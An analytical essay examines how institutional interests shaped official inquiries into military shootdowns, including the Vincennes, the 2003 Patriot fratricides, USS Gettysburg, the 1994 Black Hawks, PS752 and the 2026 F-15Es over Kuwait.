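The people who conduct inquiries have something to lose. After the Vincennes shootdown, the least damaging conclusion for the Navy was that its equipment had worked, that men under stress had made honest mistakes, and that nobody was culpable. Fogarty and the officers above him reached nearly the same conclusion. They may still have been right. Independent evidence supports their account of the equipment, but their verdict on responsibility rests mostly on their own judgment.

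### How an interest shapes a finding

An institution can steer an inquiry without anyone lying. Suppose a bus fails to stop and hits a shop, and the director of the bus company asks her deputy to investigate. He asks what the driver did in the last ten seconds, but not why the company has started running longer shifts. The company's own mechanics check the brakes. The director removes one recommendation and publishes a summary. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but readers will learn a lot about the driver and almost nothing about why the shifts got longer.

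The company influenced the result by choosing the investigator, the questions and the experts, and then by deciding what to cut and what to publish. The Navy and its superiors could have influenced the result in the same ways in 1988, and each possible conclusion would have harmed someone's interests.

| Conclusion | Who would gain | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| The crew misread correct data | Aegis and the officials responsible for it | The crew |
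| Aegis misled the crew | The crew | The Navy, which relied on Aegis to defend its carriers |
| Rogers chose an unnecessary fight | Iran, in any claim for damages | Rogers and the superiors who let him fire |
| The rules or the deployment made an accident likely | Rogers and the crew | Central Command, the Joint Chiefs and the administration |
| Iran let an airliner fly into a battle | Everyone on the American side | Iran |

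### From Fogarty's appointment to the published report

General Crist appointed Fogarty on the day of the shootdown. Fogarty was director of policy and plans at Central Command, so he worked for Crist, who would also be the first to review his report. Admiral Less, who had agreed to the plan to fire, led a task force under the same command.

*Whose perception of justice*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* about investigations of possible war crimes, offers a standard for judging this arrangement: an investigator should not be subordinate to anyone personally implicated. Belonging to the armed forces does not in itself disqualify an investigator, and military investigators can often reach the scene sooner. Fogarty's team was in Bahrain two days after the shootdown and began interviews the next day. Fogarty answered to Crist, not to Less or Rogers. Crist had no known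 part in the decision to fire, but he was responsible for the task force that had issued the "assumed enemy" order.

The inquiry's scope also mattered. According to the US Department of Defense, Fogarty examined what happened before, during and immediately after the engagement. Crowe noted that the decision to send an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf "was not a focus of the investigation", then defended it himself, arguing that Aegis was the best defense against Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could reach a ship seconds after launch. The argument is reasonable, but Fogarty had not tested it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports a different view from Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, who said the United States had put its forces in a nearly impossible position.

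Fogarty needed experts to interpret the ship's tapes. Analysts from the Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren and the Aegis program office came to Bahrain to assess the system's performance and compare its data with what the operators remembered. They probably understood the system better than anyone else, but the program office also had the most to lose if Aegis had failed.

Crist then rejected three of Fogarty's recommendations. One was to tell Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Crist said officials were already raising the appropriate points through ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Another was to reword radio warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code, so that a pilot could tell the warning was for him. Crist thought the task force's own revised warning was adequate.

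The third, Recommendation A.1, was that nobody in the Navy should face disciplinary or administrative action. Crist rejected it, giving the reason as "See paragraph 4.b", but that paragraph is missing from the released copy of his endorsement. The numbering in Crowe's endorsement also skips from paragraph 7 to paragraph 9.

### The letter of censure

Newspaper reports suggest what paragraph 4.b contained. While Crowe was still reviewing the file, the Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster* reported that the file recommended a letter of reprimand for one officer. Investigators had considered and rejected action against officers as senior as Less. After the release, the newspaper named the officer as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who from its description was Rogers's air-warfare adviser. The newspaper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears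 Captain, Crew* reported that officials faulted him for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain.

The newspaper attributed the letter to Fogarty's panel, but this conflicts with Recommendation A.1. The letter more likely came from Crist. He had sharply criticized the adviser in his endorsement, and paragraph 4 lists actions he was taking himself. A letter of censure would also explain why he could not approve a recommendation against any administrative action.

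The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn. It would not have entered Lustig's personnel file, but Carlucci said that after so much publicity no letter could be non-punitive.

If this reconstruction is right, the reviewers did not all want the same outcome. Fogarty wanted no action against anyone, Crist wanted to censure one mid-ranking officer, and Carlucci cleared everyone. Crist's position was harsher than Fogarty's, so the result did not soften at each level of review. Carlucci then overruled Crist, so the institution did not sacrifice a subordinate either.

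Two released copies of Fogarty's report, both dated 28 July, also differ from each other. One omits exactly the three recommendations that Crist rejected, while the other includes them. In one copy, Fogarty writes that Rogers "reasonably believed" the aircraft to be hostile, but in the other he writes only "believed". The difference matters because the law of war excuses only reasonable mistakes. It is unclear which wording came first or why it changed.

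### Protecting Aegis

Before Crowe had finished his review, parts of Fogarty's findings leaked. Time reported that blame had fallen "not on the machines but on the men who were operating them." Some people in Washington suspected the leak was meant to protect Aegis, which was central to the defense of the Navy's 14 carrier battle groups. A congressional aide told the magazine that if Aegis didn't work, the carrier groups could not survive. Critics had already argued that the Navy had never tested Aegis adequately and that the system suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf.

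The suspicion is a good reason to look for evidence that did not pass through the Aegis program office, and two other ships provide some. The British warship HMS Beaver recorded the Vincennes crew reading out rising altitudes in their warnings, and the crew of the Sides saw the climb on their own ship's equipment. The altitude data were correct, even if the leak served the Navy's interests.

The equipment may still have contributed to the error. A system can have the right altitude and display it badly, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes to the large screens. The phrase "men, not machines" excludes the possibility that a machine made a human mistake easier. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, which does not rule out a flaw in the design.

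The findings were also awkward for Crowe personally. Soon after the shootdown, he had told the public that the aircraft was descending toward the ship at 520 mph and an altitude of 7,500 feet. The data showed that the airliner was climbing, at about 12,000 feet and about 400 mph. He had probably repeated what the ship reported, since its message that evening gave a speed of 445 knots (512 mph) and an altitude of 7,800 feet. He could have fought to keep the contradiction out of the report, but he approved the findings.

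Crowe did not change his mind about Rogers. Trainor (1988), in an analysis for the *New York Times*, noted that Vice President George Bush, Crowe and the chief of naval operations had all defended the captain's decision when they knew few details. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a *Los Angeles Times* editorial, observed that the official verdict matched what Crowe had said within hours of the shootdown. An officer who has taken a public position is a poor choice to review the evidence for it, even if he is honest.

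### Clearing the captain

Navy tradition would have allowed a much harsher outcome. A captain is normally answerable for his crew's mistakes, including those he knew nothing about. Trainor cites the 1969 collision between the destroyer Frank E. Evans and an Australian carrier, which killed more than 70 American sailors. A junior officer had misread a signal and failed to tell the captain, but a court-martial still found the captain guilty of negligence.

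Political considerations had changed the results of earlier inquiries. In 1969 the secretary of the Navy overruled a recommendation to court-martial the captain of the Pueblo, a surveillance ship that North Korea had seized. After the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, which killed 241 servicemen, no one was held responsible. Trainor thought Carlucci was signaling to captains in the Gulf that Washington would not second-guess them when they defended their ships.

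That message had an unwelcome side. The captain of the Stark, who failed to stop an attack that killed 37 of his men, had to retire early. The captain of the Vincennes, who fired on an airliner, received no punishment. Suppose a captain cared only about his career. Let W be the career cost of wrongly holding fire and F the cost of wrongly firing. He would do best to fire whenever the probability p that the aircraft is hostile satisfies

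p > F / (F + W).

If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, he should fire when the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 50%. If wrongly firing is a tenth as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold drops to 9%. If wrongly firing isn't bad at all, he should fire at any aircraft that has the slightest chance of being hostile.

Real captains care about more than their careers, and Rogers waited at 20 miles when he had permission to fire. He also could not have known how Carlucci would treat him. The calculation therefore explains little about 3 July, but it shows what later captains could learn from the case. Carlucci may have accepted this risk deliberately, because a captain who hesitates before a real attack can lose his ship. Many of the naval officers Trainor quoted sympathized with Rogers and said they would probably have acted as he did, but they were uneasy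 about absolving a captain of his crew's errors.

The government also had a legal position to protect. Fogarty wrote that Iran had to share responsibility for the deaths. In his review, Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility and called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency "significantly negligent". This moved the blame toward people who could not respond to it, since the flight crew were dead and Iran had not taken part in the inquiry.

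His argument depends on what Iranian air traffic controllers knew. The ships had opened fire only four minutes before the airliner took off, although shots had been fired near the helicopter about half an hour earlier. *Tragedy Without Blame* objected that nobody had shown Iran could pass news from its gunboats to a civilian airport that quickly. Crowe himself thought the airliner had probably not heard about the fighting. The Americans also had trouble sharing information that morning, since Less could not check the Vincennes's report of an F-14 in time.

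The US government was also divided over paying the victims' families. The Reagan administration wanted to pay them out of compassion, without accepting blame. Some members of Congress opposed any payment, and reporters expected the report's findings against Iran to strengthen the opponents' case. A report written only to help the administration would have left out findings that made payment harder to defend.

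### The charge of concealment

The investigators had the cruiser's navigation chart and plotted its track, so they knew where it had been. The later dispute was about what officials disclosed. In 1992 Newsweek accused them of concealing that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Officials had a motive to conceal this, because it is harder to claim self-defense when a ship enters another country's waters during a fight.

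Twice during the engagement, the cruiser's crew radioed the aircraft that their ship was in international waters, when it was probably already in Iranian waters. These warnings seem to support the charge, but the phrase was routine. Fogarty included it in the improved warning he proposed for all ships, so the crew may have been following a script while their captain pursued the boats.

A broader accusation was that the United States had tried to provoke Iranian gunboats as part of a secret war on Iraq's side. Crowe denied this before the House Armed Services Committee in July 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adm. Crowe Denies Vincennes Sought to Provoke Attacks* (1992). He admitted the military had carried out some secret operations, but said disclosure would have endangered American lives and that Congress had been informed.

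Crowe was defending his own record, so his denial needs support from documents. The two accusations also need different evidence, because the ship could have been in Iranian waters, and officials could have concealed this, without any policy of provocation. An early draft that gave the ship's position and an order to remove it would be strong evidence of concealment. Censorship alone is weaker evidence, because the military also withholds information that an enemy could use.

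### The ICAO inquiry and the settlement

An outside inquiry could avoid some of these conflicts. ICAO had no ship, weapon or captain to protect, and its investigators reported that the airliner could not receive the warnings sent on the military frequency, which weakened the American case. But they depended on the US government for the cruiser's data, so they had little independent evidence about what happened in the CIC.

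Their report went to the ICAO Council, which is made up of governments with interests of their own. In March 1989 the Council deplored the shootdown and attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft, but did not condemn the United States. Iran was dissatisfied and took its case to the International Court of Justice that May.

The court never ruled on who was at fault, because the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others, but did not admit legal liability. The payment is weak evidence of fault, since a government may settle a lawsuit it expects to win. But the settlement also spared the United States a public judgment on where its ship had been and whether its captain had acted lawfully.

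### The Patriot inquiries

Several bodies with different interests investigated the 2003 shootdowns. The Army's own board of inquiry had reason to protect both the weapon and the people who managed it. Its reports are classified, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from passages that Hawley quotes. In one, the board calls Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The board thus blames the Army's training more than the operators, which reflects badly on the Army. It also takes the weapon's power for granted and treats better crews as the remedy.

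Major General Vane, who requested Hawley's study, was responsible for the branch's training at Fort Bliss. He asked how the branch had got into this situation. That question invited criticism of his own organization, which suggests that he wanted a real answer, but it also steered the study away from whether any particular commander had been negligent.

Hawley's team also had something to gain. They specialized in how people and machines work together, and they found that the Army had neglected this. The Army then asked them for two more reports, extended the project for at least another year and gave them a role in testing the next version of the software. Specialists tend to find problems in their own specialty, even when they act in good faith. The prewar operational tests are a useful check on the team's findings because the team did not produce them for this study.

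The Defense Science Board's task force worked for Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying. The board classified its full report and posted a summary, so readers can see its conclusions but not most of the evidence. It called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success", but it also recommended more human control, which required changes to the software, displays and training. Raytheon's spokesman cited this report when he told SpaceNews that Patriot had performed as designed.

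His statement may have been true, because software that applies overly broad criteria is still doing what its designers specified. A manufacturer can say "performed as designed" to rebut a claim that the product malfunctioned, but not a claim that its design was bad.

The RAF's Board of Inquiry criticized both sides, though it might have been expected to blame the Americans because an American battery had killed two RAF men. Its findings about the Tornado's transponder and the guidance to aircrew deserve extra weight because they went against the RAF's interests. British and American officials, by contrast, each stressed the other side's failure when they summarized the case.

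### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls what the suspicious aide feared in 1988 a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, although he had only limited control over what it did.

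One can check the idea against each case by asking whether the operator had little control, whether he was blamed, and whether blaming him protected the system or its makers.

| Claim | Vincennes | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| The operator had little control | Mostly false: the crew identified the aircraft and the captain fired | Partly true: the system supplied the label and left little time |
| The operator received the blame | True in the press, but the only known formal censure was withdrawn | Mostly false: the main inquiries stressed design, training and networks |
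| Blaming the operator protected the system | True: the findings cleared Aegis | Weak: the inquiries also criticized Patriot |

Neither the Vincennes nor the Patriot case clearly fits the pattern Elish describes, in which operators are publicly blamed despite having limited control over a system. The Vincennes crew was publicly blamed but its control was not limited in this way, while the Patriot crews had somewhat limited control but received much less blame. The official American account of 1988 put the main responsibility for the Vincennes shootdown on Iran, which had no control over Aegis.

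A defender of the "moral crumple zone" idea could reply that control is a matter of degree. Rogers held the firing key, but he depended on a voice circuit, a display that omitted altitude and a rule to assume that every flight from Iran was an enemy. This is a fair point about Rogers but a weaker one about the adviser, who had the correct altitude on his console. If imperfect equipment is enough to put someone in a moral crumple zone, then almost every operator is in one, and the idea no longer separates unfair blame from fair criticism.

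### How often investigators stop at human error

Research on accident reports suggests that investigators often blame people even when they have no weapon's reputation to protect. In *People or Systems?* (2009), the human-factors researcher Richard Holden reviewed the causes that the US National Transportation Safety Board gave for major airline accidents between 1999 and 2006. The board cited human actions in nearly all of them, and cited nothing else in about four-fifths.

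The board does not build or operate airliners, so an interest in protecting them cannot easily explain this pattern. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a different explanation, which is that someone tracing an accident back through its causes has to stop somewhere and tends to stop at a familiar cause with a known remedy. A person's mistake often fits, because the person was close to the event and could have acted differently, and the remedy is more training.

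Holden's figures are limited because they come from the board's short statements of cause, and the full reports behind them often discuss equipment, schedules and training at length. People also take part in almost every flight, so human actions will appear among the causes of most accidents even if investigators are perfectly fair. The sole-cause figure is more informative because it shows how often the official statement named only human actions.

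By this standard, the 1988 and 2003 inquiries did better than their reputation suggests. Fogarty made recommendations about the watch, the displays, training and airline routes. The RAF Board listed eight factors. The press reduced Fogarty's account to human error, and the headlines left out that he had also asked the Navy to redesign a screen.

### How much an interest should count

An interest in a finding makes it weaker evidence, but does not make it false. Suppose an institution investigates its own weapon. If the weapon worked, the institution says so 95% of the time. If the weapon failed, it still says that the weapon worked 60% of the time. A report clearing the weapon then multiplies the odds that it worked by only

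0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6.

An investigator who wrongly clears a failed weapon just 10% of the time would multiply those odds by 9.5. But when the self-interested institution admits a failure, its report multiplies the odds of a failure by

0.40 / 0.05 = 8.

These invented figures illustrate why a reader should trust an institution's finding more when it harms the institution than when it helps, and why even a convenient finding is slight evidence that its conclusion is true.

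*Whose perception of justice* complicates this, because it is not always obvious which finding hurts an institution. Loyalty can lead soldiers to protect a colleague, but it can also lead an institution to call one soldier a "bad apple" so that everyone else looks better. Crist apparently wanted to censure the adviser, which could have been an admission of fault within his command or a way of limiting the fault to one man. The missing paragraph 4.b might show which it was.

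The critics have interests as well. Carlson had to explain why he stayed silent, Rogers was defending his name, Newsweek had a story to sell, and Iran was pursuing a lawsuit. Almost everyone who has given an account of 3 July had something to gain or lose, so self-interest alone is not enough reason to reject what they say.

It is better to ask whether a finding has support from a source that did not share the investigators' interest. The British recording and the crew of the Sides support the altitude data in this way. Fogarty's finding that nobody was negligent has no comparable support, because all the officers who approved it belonged to the armed forces that had fired, and the court that might have tested Rogers's conduct never heard the evidence.

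## Testing the explanations against other shootdowns

In December 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired on two American jets that they had misidentified, shooting down one and nearly hitting the other. This time the Navy blamed the captain. The ship carried the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025).

The Gettysburg case supports automation bias better than either of the original cases. Together with the shootdowns of two American helicopters in 1994 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, it also points to a cause missing from all five explanations: someone had the information that would have identified the aircraft, but it did not reach the person who fired.

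### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg commanded air defense for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. The group was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships. On 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The crew therefore had good reason to expect missiles.

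Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the sequence of events from the Navy's investigation. Early on 22 December local time (11:25 p.m. Greenwich time), the cruiser fired at an F/A-18F that was returning to the carrier. The jet's two-man crew watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire.

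Two systems that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks. One was Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, which had gone down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The other was IFF. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent IFF faults, including old replies that stayed on the display and replies that the system did not match with its other tracking data. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working.

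According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the CIC was also changing shifts at the time, a helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage, and the group's airborne radar plane had a fault of its own. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew, who thought all friendly aircraft had landed, mistook them for cruise missiles.

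The crew also knew little about the night's plan. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. A joint exercise before the deployment had shrunk from ten days to two because the Navy was short of refueling ships. Nobody from the cruiser helped plan the strike, and men in the CIC did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labeled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people called for a cease-fire but others ignored or did not hear them. The battle watch captain, who should have ordered the cease-fire, did not give the order for almost five minutes.

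The two launches came about a minute apart, so only an order within that minute could have prevented the second one. The remaining four minutes of the delay mattered mainly to the third jet. Investigators nevertheless thought that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

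### Trusting equipment that had failed

The investigators criticized sailors for relying too much on information from the ship's technology and described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

Such a belief can turn silence into strong evidence. Suppose that a missile never answers an IFF query and that a friendly jet answers with probability r. The likelihood ratio of silence, missile to jet, is then

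1 / (1 − r).

If a crew thinks r is 0.99, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If IFF is so faulty that r is really 0.5, silence only doubles them. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, a crew that trusted the equipment would reach 10 to 1, or 91%, while a crew that knew about the fault would reach 1 to 5, or 17%. These figures are invented, but they show how a crew could reason correctly from a false belief about its equipment and reach a badly wrong estimate.

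Knowing about the fault might not have saved the jets, because the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. If that belief put the starting odds at 10 to 1 in favor of a missile, even the weaker evidence would have raised them to 20 to 1. The mistaken count of aircraft may have mattered as much as the IFF failure, although a working IFF system would probably have corrected both errors.

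The hardest thing to show about the Patriot crews was that they had contrary evidence available and time to use it. In the Gettysburg case, Navy investigators found both, writing that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". According to The Washington Times (2025), the report also refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft to be friendly. If these findings are right, the Gettysburg case meets the definition of automation bias.

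The fit is not perfect, because the screens showed the jets only as "unknown" and the crew decided they were missiles, whereas in a Patriot battery the software supplied the missile label. The sailors on the Gettysburg trusted the machine when it failed to show a friendly aircraft, then drew a further conclusion themselves, somewhat as the identification supervisor did on the Vincennes.

Readers also cannot easily check what the investigators meant by sufficient information. Breaking Defense calls this report the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on the Truman's deployment. A friendly symbol on the lawyer's screen at 11:25 would have been little use to the captain if it appeared as the first missile launched. A symbol that someone in his own CIC had seen two minutes earlier would be much stronger evidence against him.

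The IFF fault cannot by itself explain why this crew fired, either. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault affected ships across the fleet, and that more than 30 surface warships had fought in the area. The Gettysburg's long separation from its group might explain the difference, but only if other cruisers had spent more time with theirs, and the Navy's public summary gives no figures for those ships.

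The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF malfunction. The statement may rule out broken hardware but not faulty software. Either way, the Navy conceded many more problems with its equipment than it had in 1988, when Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed.

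### Stress, command and rules on the Gettysburg

Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the men on watch to understand what was happening. This is as cautious as Fogarty's 1988 wording about stress and has the same weakness. The crew were under attack and had just changed shifts, and stress might explain why nobody questioned the display. But if IFF had failed, a rested sailor would also have seen "unknown", so stress is not needed to explain why the display was wrong.

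There is little sign that Captain Justin Hodges was aggressive. He told investigators that he was surprised when strike jets were reassigned to defend the group against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to voice his concern. A cautious officer might do that, but it doesn't show his state of mind when he fired.

The organization around him looks much worse. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a shipmate is about to make a mistake. The same criticism could apply to the crew of the Vincennes, where one officer suggested that the aircraft was commercial but did not press the point.

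Some of these problems were on record before the shootdown, so hindsight is less of a worry. The IFF and Link 16 faults had recurred for weeks, and the shortened exercise was a known compromise. A strike group official complained that units "never got the chance to say" that something did not work and try another way, but that complaint appears in an investigation conducted after the shootdown.

It is unknown whether the rules of engagement were too loose. The public findings concern what the crew believed about the contacts more than what the rules allowed. A ship must be free to shoot down a cruise missile within seconds, so requiring much more proof would have been dangerous that night.

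### One Navy, two standards

In 1988 Crowe judged Rogers by what was in his mind when he fired, and found that he had no other prudent course. In 2025 the Navy measured the decision of the Gettysburg's captain against the "totality of information available" to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". (TWZ prints "responsible" in place of "reasonable", but several other outlets agree on "reasonable".)

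These standards can give opposite verdicts on the same conduct. The table applies each to both captains.

| Standard | Rogers, 1988 | Captain of the Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the captain believed | Prudent (the official verdict) | Probably prudent, because he believed that cruise missiles were approaching |
| All the information available | Probably at fault, because the consoles showed a climb and the automatic IFF showed only Mode III | Neither reasonable nor prudent (the official verdict) |

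The second row depends on what "available" means. Rogers had the information if a reviewer counts everything on the ship's consoles, but this is less clear if the reviewer counts only what a captain could have learned by himself in the time he had, although Rogers could have glanced at his own console. The 2025 investigators seem to have taken the broader view. They faulted Hodges's decision even though they accepted that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

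The facts also differed, mostly to Hodges's disadvantage. His targets were jets from his own strike group, returning to the carrier he was there to protect, and he should have expected them. His crew fired a second time after the first missile had hit a friendly jet. Rogers's crew had broadcast nine warnings, and his superior had agreed to the plan to fire. The investigators also held that Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew before that night. Rogers's watch had weaknesses too, but General Crist thought Rogers had no reason to foresee their effect.

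Hodges, however, had worse equipment than Rogers, because the Gettysburg's screens failed to identify the jets. If faulty information excuses a captain, Hodges has the better excuse in this respect.

The number of victims cannot explain the harsher verdict on Hodges. Rogers's missiles killed 290 people and Hodges's killed nobody, so outcome bias of the kind found in experiments would have made the verdict on Rogers harsher. The victims' identity is a more plausible influence. The aircrew shot down in 2024 were Americans from Hodges's own strike group, and they survived. Air Force Times reports that they were upset at an apparent lack of accountability, and that an outsider posted their account on social media. The families of Flight 655's passengers had no comparable voice inside the US Navy.

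Older cases fit this pattern. The captains of the Frank E. Evans and the Stark each lost his career or faced a court-martial, and the dead in both cases were American sailors. The Vincennes is the exception among the four cases and the only one whose victims were foreigners. But four cases are very few, and they differ in many other ways. The captain of the Stark, for example, lost his career for failing to defend his ship, which is close to the opposite of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

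The military's position had also changed. In 1988 the United States was still confronting Iran at sea, senior officials had publicly defended Rogers within days, and admitting fault could have helped Iran in court. No foreign government had a claim over the loss of an American jet. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the 2025 investigation, commanded a different strike group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the investigation, wrote against his own interest that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group.

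The 2025 inquiry was less open in other respects. The Navy withheld the names of those responsible and any punishments they received. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official told reporters that the measures could range from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but would not say who had received which. Hodges's departure from the ship in January 2025 is poor evidence of punishment because accounts of it differ. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not indicate whether the Navy fired him for cause.

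The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on the site Station HYPO, objects that only the captain knows what happened and that everyone else is an armchair quarterback. The post is right that only the captain can say what he believed, which is why the 1988 standard is so hard to apply against a captain. But he is no better placed than an investigator to know what the other screens showed.

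The change of standard is enough to explain the different verdicts, since either standard would probably have treated the two men alike if applied to both. It doesn't explain why the Navy used a lenient standard in one case and a strict one in the other. The Navy's interests, the victims' nationality and some of the facts all changed in ways that would favor this result, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. The 2025 standard is closer to the law of war, under which decisions are judged by the information that was reasonably available.

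### The 1994 Black Hawks

Another American shootdown shows how much investigators can miss if they look only for the people who made mistakes. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past to identify the helicopters by sight and had mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type. The crew of an AWACS, an airborne radar and control plane, had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not stop the attack.

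An investigator looking for errors would find several here. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement that they were Hinds. The AWACS controllers stayed silent. The investigator could stop there and recommend better recognition training and firmer controllers.

Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, asked in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000) why those errors had been possible. Nancy Leveson, whose method McCarthy applied to the Tornado, asked much the same question in a 2002 analysis with Polly Allen and Margaret-Anne Storey. They found arrangements that no single person had made by mistake that morning:

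- The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft in the zone before they had swept it, but Army helicopters had routinely been entering earlier.
- The helicopters transmitted an IFF code meant for flights outside the zone, so the fighters' query in that mode got no matching answer.
- The helicopters and fighters were on different radio frequencies, and neither crew could hear the other.
- The AWACS crew had divided responsibility for the area in a way that left nobody clearly in charge of the helicopters.

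Snook called this process "practical drift". Each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its own work, and the adaptations do no harm until two units have to work together and each assumes that the other is following the original rules. Retraining the two pilots would not have fixed the wrong code or the separate frequencies.

The systems analysis explains the conditions very well, but it is also incomplete. Similar conditions had existed on many earlier days when nobody fired, so explaining 14 April still requires the misidentification. The helicopters were slow and threatened nobody, so a critic can fairly ask why the pilots did not look again. A court-martial acquitted the only officer the Air Force tried, a member of the AWACS crew, and many relatives felt that nobody had been held accountable for the deaths.

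The helicopter case weakens the argument that a visual check would have prevented the Vincennes crew's misidentification. Two trained pilots looked at the helicopters in daylight and saw what they expected to see. This supports the idea that scenario fulfillment can occur outside a gunfight and without an automated system labeling the target as hostile.

### Ukraine International Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an air-defense unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation. The government denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot down the plane.

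Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the unit had recently moved and that its crew had failed to realign the system with north. The error was more than 100 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator could not get a message through to his commanders and fired without permission. The investigators thus attributed the shootdown to a chain of errors by a few men in one unit.

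A Canadian government forensic team published a review that year because many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown and thought the operator had probably acted on his own. But it held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that led to it, above all for leaving the airspace open to airliners on a night when their forces were on high alert. It also criticized Iran for concentrating on low-level personnel. The Canadians had no access to the unit, its crew or its records, so they were better able to challenge which causes Iran emphasized than to test its account of the alignment.

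Iran had rejected the American explanation that the 1988 shootdown was a mistake made under pressure, but it now offered a similar explanation for its own shootdown. Operator error was the least damaging cause for the Iranian government, which was running the investigation, though it may still be the true one. The most secure point, common to both accounts, is that air traffic controllers had cleared the flight for takeoff, and the man who fired either did not know this or did not connect it with the target on his screen.

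### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case shows how quickly people can settle on an explanation. On 2 March 2026, just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait, three US F-15E fighters went down during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. The same day, CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

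Early findings reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) adds that specialists who studied footage concluded that an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. Suspicion had fallen on Patriot, which Kuwait operates, understandably after 2003, and some commentators warned about artificial intelligence in air defense. 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* still mentions rival reports of surface-to-air missiles.

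CENTCOM's first statement may have been correct, because "air defenses" can include fighters. Readers assumed it meant a missile battery. If a pilot did fire all three missiles, lessons about automatic firing modes have little bearing on the case, though he may still have relied on a faulty IFF result or a wrong report from the ground.

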